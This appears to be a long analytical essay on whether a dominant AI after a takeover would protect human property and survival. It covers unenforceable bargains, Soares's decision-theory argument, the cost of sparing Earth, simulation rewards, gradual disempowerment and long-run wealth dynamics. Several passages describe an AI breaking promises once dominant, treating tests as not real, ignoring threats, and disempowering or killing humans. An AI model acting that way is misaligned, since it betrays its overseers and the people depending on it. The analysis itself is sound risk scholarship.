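An AI that values welfare poses a different danger if it doesn't care whose welfare it is. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical, one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds. An AI that wanted to maximise happiness could then increase the total by replacing each human with 120 happy digital minds. To protect humans, it has to care about the particular people who already exist.

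The AI that values choices has the best reason to protect property, because owning things lets people carry out plans that others think foolish. It would still have to overrule some choices, such as a decision to make a trillion copies of oneself at other people's expense. It might also come to believe that it knew better than people did what they would choose if they thought clearly. It could then take their property on the grounds that they would choose to give it up.

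### A promise that nobody can enforce

Humans could bargain for protection while they still have something to offer. They might agree to release an AI from confinement, or to let it run more of the economy, if it promises that people will always keep their property. Suppose the AI expects a payoff of 10 if humans refuse and 100 if they accept, minus 5 if it keeps the promise. Both sides would gain from the deal. But once the AI is dominant, it gets 95 by keeping the promise and 100 by breaking it.

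Olson's patient ruler keeps the peace for the sake of later gains, and so does Salib and Goldstein's trading AI. In this case, humans have already sold the one thing the AI wanted, so it has no future trade to lose. Assadi describes this commitment problem, and treaties did not solve it for the Cherokees.

A bargain of this kind needs something that will still bind the AI afterwards. The two sides might build a treaty bot to enforce it. But a treaty bot that could force a dominant AI to honour the bargain would be the real singleton, and humans would depend on its goals instead. They would also have to trust its design, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could check it. A weaker treaty bot would be easier to build safely, but the AI could ignore it.

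Humans might instead give the AI a final goal of keeping its promises, which it would then protect from change like any other final goal. This would work if humans knew how to do it, but they could then presumably make the AI care about them directly. The protection would also depend on how the promise was worded, because an AI that cared about the letter of an agreement might interpret "property" very narrowly.

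An AI might keep its word even with no enforcer and no special fondness for promises, for a reason suggested by a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave alone a second box containing $1,000. The contents of the closed box are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000. But if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, people who take only the closed box end up richer on average, and some theorists conclude that a rational agent would do the same. An AI that reasoned like this might keep a promise to humans because they would have released it only if they foresaw that it would keep the promise.

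Soares accepts this style of reasoning but argued in 2022 that it wouldn't save humans. Suppose the AI promised them a share $s$ of everything, and let $d$ be the probability that their decision to release it really depended on whether it would pay. An AI that pays gets $1-s$. An AI that doesn't pay gets everything unless humans would have noticed, which is worth $1-d$ on average. It therefore pays only if

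$$d>s.$$

If humans asked for half the universe, $d$ would have to be more than one half for the AI to give it to them. Suppose they released the AI because it seemed to have a 50% chance of being honest, and a 50% chance of half the universe was better than what they expected from the next AI. They would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, so their decision didn't depend on what this AI would do. $d$ is therefore close to zero, and the AI keeps everything.

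A smaller request is easier to satisfy. If humans asked for 1%, $d$ would only have to exceed 1%. Soares considers a request for a single star system, which he puts at about $10^{-24}$ of the resources within reach. He thinks a superintelligence could put the chance that humans had looked in the right place even lower than that. That would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses all landing the same way. This is possible, but an AI that allowed for mistakes in its own reasoning might never be so sure of anything. Humans with some ability to read an AI's mind would therefore do better to ask for very little.

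Soares adds that people able to verify such a promise could instead build an AI that was good to them unconditionally. He is probably right in the long run, because they could reject one AI after another until they found one that passed. But checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so there might be a time when humans could verify a promise but not yet know how to build an AI that cared about them. A promise made then might be worth having, but it would be worth less as the AI learned more, because the AI could later work out what the people who released it had been able to see.

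### What it would cost to leave the Sun shining on Earth

Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and Earth blocks a disc. With Earth's radius $R$ at about 6,400 km and its distance from the Sun $D$ at about 150 million km, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi D^2}=\frac{R^2}{4D^2}\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Some people conclude that an AI with the whole solar system to use would not bother to take Earth's share.

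Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Critics pointed out that Arnault gives a good deal to charity. But he chooses the causes, and Yudkowsky's point was only that people don't buy something they don't want just because it is cheap. This correctly answers the claim that the size of the solar system will keep humans safe.

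Protecting humans may also require an AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Machines surrounding the Sun would give off heat, and some of it would reach Earth, so leaving a gap for the light wouldn't be enough to keep the climate bearable. The Sun's matter is valuable too. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to the energy in its mass. An AI that wanted to turn the Sun into computers would have to give up nearly all the nearby mass to leave the Sun shining.

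However, the AI could take the Sun apart and light Earth with a lamp. A lamp that fused hydrogen and turned 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into light would burn about 280 kg a second, or about four trillionths of the Sun's mass in a billion years. The AI would also have to keep Earth in a suitable orbit, but the upkeep would take only a tiny share of its resources.

Keeping people alive without preserving the planet would take even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more power, but far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that wanted to save people with as few resources as possible might therefore move them somewhere compact and use the planet for something else. They would survive but lose any land they owned.

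### How small a concern would be enough

Christiano argues that an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to protect them, because doing so would use so few of its resources. By care he means kindness, or concern for what the weak agents who happen to exist want for themselves. He thinks people would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. An AI might well have a similar concern, because a mind with many untidy preferences has many chances to include this one. AIs also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for seeming kind. Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, even if only through war and rapid industrialisation.

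If an AI gave humans a billionth of the Sun's output, they would have more than twice the solar energy that now reaches Earth. A trillionth would be too little to light the whole planet, but it would give each of eight billion people about 48 kilowatts, nearly 500 times the power a human body uses.

Competition would rarely stop an AI from devoting such a small share of its resources to humans. If one AI lineage devotes a billionth of its growth to humans and its rival devotes nothing, the rival gains one extra doubling for every billion, and growth would run out of atoms within a few hundred doublings. But an all-out race among AIs could greatly increase the resources needed to protect humans. If the AIs' factories heated the oceans, humans would need elaborate shelters, and an AI that cared only very slightly about them might not provide any. A singleton that had already won could work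 more slowly, though it might still be in some hurry to reach galaxies moving out of range.

Whether an AI would become more generous to humans as it got richer depends on how it values them. If it always spent a fixed share of its resources on humans, they would get more as it grew. But suppose it valued a year of human life as much as five paperclips, and the sunlight that falls on Earth could make a trillion paperclips a year. Eight billion people would be worth 40 billion paperclips a year to it, so it would take the sunlight. It would do the same if it owned a billion other stars and Earth were a tiny share of its wealth, because it would still value a year of life at only five paperclips. Its wealth would help humans only if it cared less about each extra paperclip as it acquired more of them.

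Soares agrees that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on humans in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would spend them that way. An AI might grant people's every wish, and only the most careful wishers would stay alive and well. It isn't obvious whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares thinks that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it whatever it wanted.

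He also argues that a small budget for humans would not protect them if the AI could spend it on something similar that it liked better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but if the same $5 could also lead the fish to eventually learn about friendship, he would choose that instead. An AI might look at humans in the same way and improve them until they were no longer recognisable.

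Christiano replied that most people try a different kind of help when they find that somebody dislikes their help, without needing a complete theory of what that person would want after ideal reflection. Humans could tell the AI that they didn't want to die or be remade, and an AI that cared at all about their preferences would presumably listen. In response, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

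Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano can all accept that an AI with no concern for humans would take the sunlight, and that an AI with the right kind of concern could leave it to them with little sacrifice. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have any such concern, and about whether a slight concern would lead it to let people live as they chose.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI is unlikely to be kind to humans, because humans became kind through a long series of accidents that machine training would not repeat. Christiano answers that if kindness has many separate sources in humans, other minds probably have some sources of their own. There is very little evidence to settle this, since humans are only one example and an AI that behaves kindly while kindness is rewarded might behave differently once it was dominant. Still, Christiano seems right that nobody should be nearly certain that an AI would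 not care about humans.

Soares's doubt matters more for property, though. An AI could keep people safe and contented, as a good owner keeps a dog, without ever letting them decide anything important. Property is mostly a right to decide things, so it is one of the first things an AI would leave out if its kindness were slight or clumsy.

### Someone stronger might be watching

An AI that had beaten every rival on Earth might still not be the strongest agent in existence. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of distant civilisations, a god, or whoever is running this world as a simulation. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains very advanced civilisations.

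The host might have norms that even a dominant AI has reason to follow. If the host can reach the AI, now or later, it can reward or punish the AI directly. If it can't, it may still control places the AI cares about, and treat them better or worse depending on how it expects the AI to behave. An AI that understood this might show restraint here to get something it wants elsewhere.

Bostrom doesn't claim that these norms would protect humans. He imagines several ways of weighing the wishes of the host's members, including one vote per person and one vote per joule of energy. If votes went by energy, humans would have almost no say compared with the AI that had replaced them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response to Bostrom, objects that his framework needs better grounds for its assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AIs.

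Since sparing Earth is so cheap, even a small chance of a reward could justify it. Suppose it costs the AI 4.5 parts in 10 billion of one star's output, and a stronger power might repay it with the whole output of another star. Let $p$ be the probability of a reward for sparing humans, and $q$ the probability of an equal reward for not sparing them. The AI should spare them if

$$p-q>4.5\times 10^{-10},$$

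or about 1 in 2.2 billion.

Soares sees no reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. They might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, which would make $q$ as large as $p$, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If the simulators would accept a small number of corkscrews, the AI could make those and spare Earth as well. But each star has only enough resources for about two billion such gestures, so the AI would need a reason to put humans near the top of the list. One possible reason is that anyone who simulates the early history of AI may well be descended from a species like humans, or have been built by one, and may care how AIs treat their makers. Nobody knows how much weight this deserves.

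Humans might also try to act as the stronger power themselves. They could resolve that, if they ever controlled the future, they would simulate many AIs like this one and reward those that had been generous. Soares considers a version in which an AI that leaves half the universe to humans receives 1% of the universe in return. The AI would end up with 51% if it were generous and 100% if it took everything, so it takes everything. The offer would look much better to the AI if humans asked only for Earth, but it would still fail if the AI was sure enough that it wasn't in one of their simulations.

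Soares thinks an AI would be sure it was not in a test, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any test that humans could build. He also expects an AI to ignore threats of punishment, since an agent known to give in would attract more threats.

Uncertainty about stronger powers could disappear as the AI learned more. Bostrom compares this uncertainty to a "veil of ignorance". People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to choose fair rules, and may lose it once they find out. He was writing about a later and better-informed humanity, but the same could happen to an AI. If the AI began by putting the chance of a reward at one in a million, evidence that halved this estimate about eleven times would bring it below the threshold of 1 in 2.2 billion.

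However, the AI may never get that evidence. Exploration might show that there were no aliens nearby, and the computing power around it might rule out a simulation run by humans, but neither would rule out a simulator with far greater resources. The AI might also find a stronger civilisation and learn that it admired restraint, or that it had no interest in the matter. As the AI grows older and learns more, this motive could therefore strengthen or disappear, which makes it hard to rely on.

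### Humans as something to study

Killing humans is irreversible, so an AI that wasn't sure what they might be good for would have some reason to wait. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Humans would be the AI's only example of a species that had built an AI, and studying them might help it predict what other civilisations were like.

Suppose keeping humanity alive for a century takes 1 unit of the AI's resources, and there is a one in a thousand chance that humans will turn out to be worth 5,000 units. On average they are worth 5 units, so the AI keeps them alive. Now suppose the AI could store scans of their brains, their genomes and their libraries using almost no resources, and that these records would serve just as well in 99.9% of the cases where humans turned out to be useful. Living humans would then add only 0.005 units to the value of the records,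 much less than the 1 unit needed to keep them alive.

Even if the AI needed living people, it could learn nearly everything it wanted from ten million of them, about one person in 800. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common any trait is to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. A sample that size would probably miss a trait that only one person in a million has, but a sample of ten million would almost certainly include it.

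These people might have property if the AI wanted to learn how free human societies develop. It would have to leave their courts and markets alone, because interfering would distort the results. But it might also want to run experiments, such as confiscating all their property to see how they respond. The AI would also learn less from watching them each century. Once it understood humans well enough, it could simulate their societies instead, as Bostrom expects members of the cosmic host to be able to do.

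Soares mentions that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. If the aliens were kind, they might run the scans and give the people somewhere to live. This could bring some people back, but it would not protect their property.

The table does not list the small amount of resources needed to protect humans as a separate reason, because it would matter only if the AI already had another reason to protect them.

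| Reason | What it would protect | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI values human welfare | Lives and comfort, but property only where owners manage it best | A new view of what welfare is, or happier minds that cost less, if it doesn't mind whose welfare it promotes |
| The AI values human choices | Property, as a means of carrying out one's own plans | A belief that it knows what people would choose better than they do |
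| The AI values legal titles | Deeds, including those of companies, but not people who own nothing | A change in what it counts as a valid title |
| A promise made before the AI was dominant | Whatever humans bargained for | Dominance, unless the AI values keeping its word or thinks humans could have foreseen a betrayal |
| A very slight concern for humans | Survival, though perhaps not on Earth or with any control over their lives | A race that makes protection expensive, or a similar project that the AI prefers |
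| A possible reward from a stronger power | Whatever the AI thinks that power wants, which may be only a record | Evidence that no such power exists or that it doesn't care about humans |
| The value of humans as a source of information | A record or a small sample | Enough knowledge to do without them, or good simulations |

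## What secure property would give humans over the long run

If one of these reasons lasts and a dominant AI enforces every human's property rights for as long as there are humans, people would be safe from theft. They could still become poor, because their property could lose its value or be too small to support all their descendants.

### Living on capital when wages collapse

*Superintelligence 17* summarises a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which machines drive human wages down while property rights stay strong. Capital, which includes the AIs, would then earn all the income, and that income would be so large that humans who own capital would become very rich.

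Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40% even as owners have accumulated more capital. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers earn more. This limit on capital's share disappears once robots can use the hammers, because owners can then add robots as well.

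A standard formula for output makes the difference clear. Let $K$ be capital, $L$ labour, and $\rho$ a measure of how easily one replaces the other:

$$Y=(K^{\rho}+L^{\rho})^{1/\rho},\qquad \text{capital's share}=\frac{K^{\rho}}{K^{\rho}+L^{\rho}}.$$

If an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, capital earns half of all income. Suppose capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. If $\rho=-1$, capital is a poor substitute for labour, and its share of income falls to about 1%. If $\rho=\tfrac12$, capital can largely replace labour, and its share rises to 91%. Wages also rise in the second case, from 2 to 11, so a shrinking labour share doesn't by itself make workers poor. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high after full automation. The low wages Bostrom describes require machines that replace workers completely and cost little to run.

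Even modest savings might be enough to live on. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5%. At 30% a year, someone with $100,000 in shares would earn $30,000 in the first year and could spend $10,000 of it. If she spent a third of the return every year and reinvested the rest, she would have $3.8 million after twenty years.

Many people have no such savings. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half own about 1% of all publicly traded shares held by American households, while the richest 1% own 54%. The poorer half's wealth is mostly housing, and an old house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an economy of data centres and robot factories. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of that price pays for land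 that might be useful later.

Poor countries have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich countries by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it, but this stops helping once equipment doesn't need workers. Income from natural resources can only partly replace this, since they currently earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

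People without capital would depend on charity or redistribution. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to avoid this by having the government buy every citizen a diversified portfolio at 18, with temporary limits on selling it. This would be much easier to arrange before the transition, while most voters still have wages and governments still need their work.

Among those who do own capital, relative wealth might stay fixed. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises an argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to diverge instead, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. Different attitudes to risk could also make fortunes diverge. If an investment doubles or halves each year with equal probability, an owner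 who always keeps half her money in it will typically grow about 6% richer a year, but one who puts in everything, or nothing, will typically stay where she started. After a century, the first owner would typically have about 360 times as much as the others.

### How new capital could overtake old

Landowners dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. They had the capital that factories, canals and railways required, and they controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that human owners would also become a minor force, even if growth were peaceful and the law protected all their property titles.

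In his explanation, a landlord could charge his tenants nearly everything they produced beyond what they needed to live, because everybody needed land and a farm's yield was easy to predict. The landlord knew much less about factories. If a field was worth 10 a year to a farmer and 100 to a mill owner, and the landlord asked for 20, the mill owner kept 80 and could save it towards another mill. Similarly, AIs could keep part of what they produced and build up their own capital if they knew more than their human investors.

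Landowners could have sold their fields and bought shares in industry, but Millidge argues that it is very hard to own a share of everything. Index funds hold established firms, but most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms, and some of the best need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Investors also have little control over managers who understand the business better than they do, and this gap would widen if the managers were superhuman.

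If humans lose 1% of their share of the economy to AIs in each round of growth and never regain any, their share will halve after 69 rounds. Millidge expects a much faster decline because he thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value, though people might live far better during the decline than they do now. A commenter on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, agreed that humans would probably lose power but denied that losing it peacefully had to be bad.

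The arithmetic changes if wealth also flows back to humans. If humans lose a fraction $a$ of their share in each round and regain a fraction $b$ of the AIs' share, the human share settles at

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A tax that returned 1% of AI wealth to humans in each round would hold their share at half if the leak were 1%, but at about 2% if the leak were 50%.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether wealth would leak from humans to AIs at all. He sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital, because a human can compete by letting her AIs make as much money as possible without supervision, and still own whatever they make. AIs could also invest on humans' behalf, which would reduce the ignorance that hurt the landlords. If AIs did earn wages, they might copy themselves until wages fell to subsistence, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also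 tax AI income at more than 50%.

These are good replies if the AIs are loyal to their owners, but they don't show that all human owners would do well. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors often can't buy into such firms. But that restriction gives AIs no advantage over humans, so it is a better argument that rich humans will get richer relative to poor ones than that AIs will get richer relative to humans.

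How much humans would gain from secure property over the long run depends largely on whether AIs may own property too. Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants AIs to have this right so that they have something to lose. It would also let AIs accumulate capital, so humans might be safer but own a shrinking share of the economy.

### Losing property without a crime

A government can tax an owner out of her land even if her legal title is secure. Economists often favour land taxes because, as Trammell and Patel note, taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it and nobody can move it abroad. If a family lives on a plot that could earn $100,000 a year as a solar farm, and investors want a 5% return, the plot would sell for $2 million without a tax. If the government takes 99% of what the land could earn, a buyer would keep $1,000 a year and pay only $20,000 for the plot. The family would owe $99,000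 a year to stay, and if it couldn't pay, it would have to sell for a hundredth of the old price.

If AIs had most of the votes, they could pass such a tax and share the revenue. They wouldn't have to mention humans in the tax law. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical, a human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds. Suppose there are 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion humans, and the government taxes energy at a flat rate and divides the revenue equally among them all. Each digital mind would get back about 1.12 units for the 1 unit it paid in tax, while each human would pay 120 units and get back the same amount as a digital mind.

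Natural resources would account for only 5% of total income at first, so even a land tax that took nearly all resource income would start small. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The same tax would then take nearly all income.

AIs might hesitate because others could later tax them in the same way. But this fear seems weaker than the fear of open confiscation, because the tax falls most heavily on whoever uses land and energy least productively, and an AI might expect to stay productive for a long time.

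People could also sign their property away. Whoever enforces titles will normally enforce sales too, including those that a superhumanly persuasive AI has talked the owner into. Trammell and Patel suggest that a legal limit on how fast people may spend their wealth might be necessary to stop them from running down assets that they and their heirs will always depend on. Such a limit would protect owners by restricting their property rights.

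### Institutions that no longer depend on people

Tax and contract laws benefit humans only to the extent that the institutions making them serve human interests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that humans could lose control of their institutions without a sudden takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, as AIs become better than human experts in many connected areas, firms stop needing human workers, AIs produce more and more of the culture, and an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively with little participation from citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people can't reverse the change.

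People who live entirely off their property depend more heavily on the state's protection than workers do, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. People may also formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much it collects or what the government does with it. Humans could similarly remain the registered owners of firms while AIs made all the decisions. The King's loss of control was less gradual than it looks, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

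Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of useful human labour. People have political power partly because others need their work, but they might also have it because they could do great damage. Society would have to preserve that power deliberately, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. Someone who had helped make the case for gradual disempowerment replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, the state would have a reason to keep fewer humans at liberty. This reply is convincing about weapons, but it leaves open whether people could find a safer form of leverage.

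Davidson doubts that everybody would lose power if AIs reliably did what their users wanted. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and he asks why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals. He also thinks people could respond to a gradual problem as it developed. His argument is reassuring mainly for those few dozen people. Everyone else might still own shares, but the people writing the tax laws might no longer need these shareholders.

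Jedlička makes a different objection, that the argument includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also organise against changes they dislike, and they may do so before the changes arrive. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of losing power to AI could similarly produce a large political conflict long before AIs could replace everyone. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society drifts into disaster without resisting. But resistance works best early, because a strike achieves little once employers don't need workers, and a robot army would make a revolt much easier to suppress.

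A post titled *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions whether institutions today serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, humans have less protection to lose than the argument assumes, and less time to improve it.

### What a singleton could prevent, and what it could do itself

Millidge's remedy is to prevent AIs from forming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and earn their own living. A singleton could enforce this ban everywhere. It could also require every new firm to give, say, a tenth of its shares to a fund that belongs to all humans, which no index fund can do.

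A single dominant AI could collect taxes that separate countries can't. Trammell and Patel argue that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this claim from the one about wages, and notes that the discussion also involves how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

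The argument for a global tax is that capital moves easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of it after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. Owners might also move robot factories to international waters or outer space, but under a singleton the tax would apply everywhere.

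A singleton able to tax capital for humans' benefit could also impose a land tax that drives them off their land, and they could not escape it by moving to another country. The singleton would remove one cause of gradual disempowerment, the pressure on rival states and firms to replace people or fall behind. But its own institutions would still not need people, so ending the competition would not by itself make those institutions serve human interests.

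Under a singleton, owning shares might matter less than it seems. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private capital in an automated economy is presumably to spread power widely. If that didn't matter, the state could own all the capital, let AI entrepreneurs compete to use it, and pay everyone a share of the proceeds. But shares wouldn't let humans overrule a singleton, and it could cancel them as easily as it could cancel payments. People would still want homes, workshops and other things they could make decisions about, but they could have these without owning much of the economy.

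### A rich family with too many heirs

Enforcing titles does nothing to limit the number of people who share them. Imagine ten relatives who jointly own $100 million. The estate grows by 3% a year after they have paid their living costs, and the family grows by 5%. If each member starts with $w_0$, wealth per head after $t$ years is

$$w_t=w_0\left(\frac{1.03}{1.05}\right)^t,$$

which halves every $\ln 2/\ln(1.05/1.03)$, or about 36, years.

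| Year | Estate | Heirs | Wealth per heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |
| 36 | $290 million | 58 | $5 million |
| 100 | $1.9 billion | 1,300 | $1.5 million |
| 200 | $37 billion | 173,000 | $214,000 |
| 360 | $4.2 trillion | 425 million | $9,800 |

If an heir needs $200,000 to live on the returns, the average heir falls below this after about 203 years, even though nobody has stolen anything and the estate is bigger than ever. Humans could keep up this population growth without new technology. The Hutterites, with nine children per woman, would grow by roughly 5% a year if generations were about 31 years apart. Digital minds could multiply much faster. If an owner with $10 million made copies that doubled in number every month, there would be 4,096 successors after a year, with about $2,500 each.

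A family could keep its estate intact by leaving everything to one heir or putting it in a trust that can't be divided, but the other descendants would inherit nothing and might be unable to earn a living. The inheritance rule determines which descendants are poor but doesn't limit the number of descendants.

Secure property protects families who have few children and save. Trammell and Patel conclude that, in an economy that runs on capital, people with high birth rates would not come to own most of the wealth. They expect the opposite if governments permanently cap inequality. For example, two people have 100 each. One has a single child, the other has four, and their descendants keep the same family sizes. Without redistribution, the only child inherits 100 and each of the four gets 25. If the government equalises wealth, all five get 40, and the larger family's total rises from 100 to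 160. If it does so again in the next generation, that family has 16 of the 17 people and 94% of the wealth.

A reader of *Superintelligence 17* thought that many people hold conflicting views. They want to give capital to those who have none, but they would hate a world with an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. The reader thought that continual redistribution from families that limit their numbers leads to such a world. Redistribution has this result only if nobody limits reproduction, so a singleton that wanted both general comfort and some equality would need to control copying as well as enforce property rights.

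### Fixed titles and people who come later

Someone who inherits nothing in a fully automated economy may be worse off than a poor person today, because she may have no wage to save from. Trammell and Patel say that a person who squandered a fortune could essentially never recover it, and neither could his heirs. If owners live forever, or leave their wealth to trusts that must follow their instructions, a mind created in the year 5000 could find that everything belongs to people who happened to own shares in the 21st century.

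The owners could answer that they got their property under the rules of their time, and that they kept their own families small while others didn't. They could add that if every new mind had a claim on their wealth, anyone could spend it by making copies. These complaints are reasonable against whoever made the copies, but harder to press against the copies themselves, who didn't choose to exist. The owners also couldn't easily claim to deserve their incomes more, since Trammell and Patel expect income in such a world to have almost nothing to do with merit.

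Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. They think this would deter less saving than taxing the living would, because people care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own. Around half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to. But owners who didn't die would leave no inheritances to tax. Free copying would also make the grants as unaffordable as Bostrom's guaranteed income.

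Another reader of *Superintelligence 17* expected people to avoid such problems by not counting digital minds as persons. This would simplify property law, but if digital minds can suffer, it would only hide the conflict.

A singleton could admit newcomers at a fixed rate. Suppose 8 billion people own $1 million each. A yearly levy of 0.1% on all wealth would then give $200,000 each to 40 million newcomers a year. If the economy grows by more than about 0.1% a year, the original owners keep getting richer. But if growth has stopped and nobody dies, there will be 40 billion people after 800 years, with $200,000 each on average. From then on, the singleton could endow a new mind only if an existing owner died or gave something up, or if it let somebody fall below the minimum.
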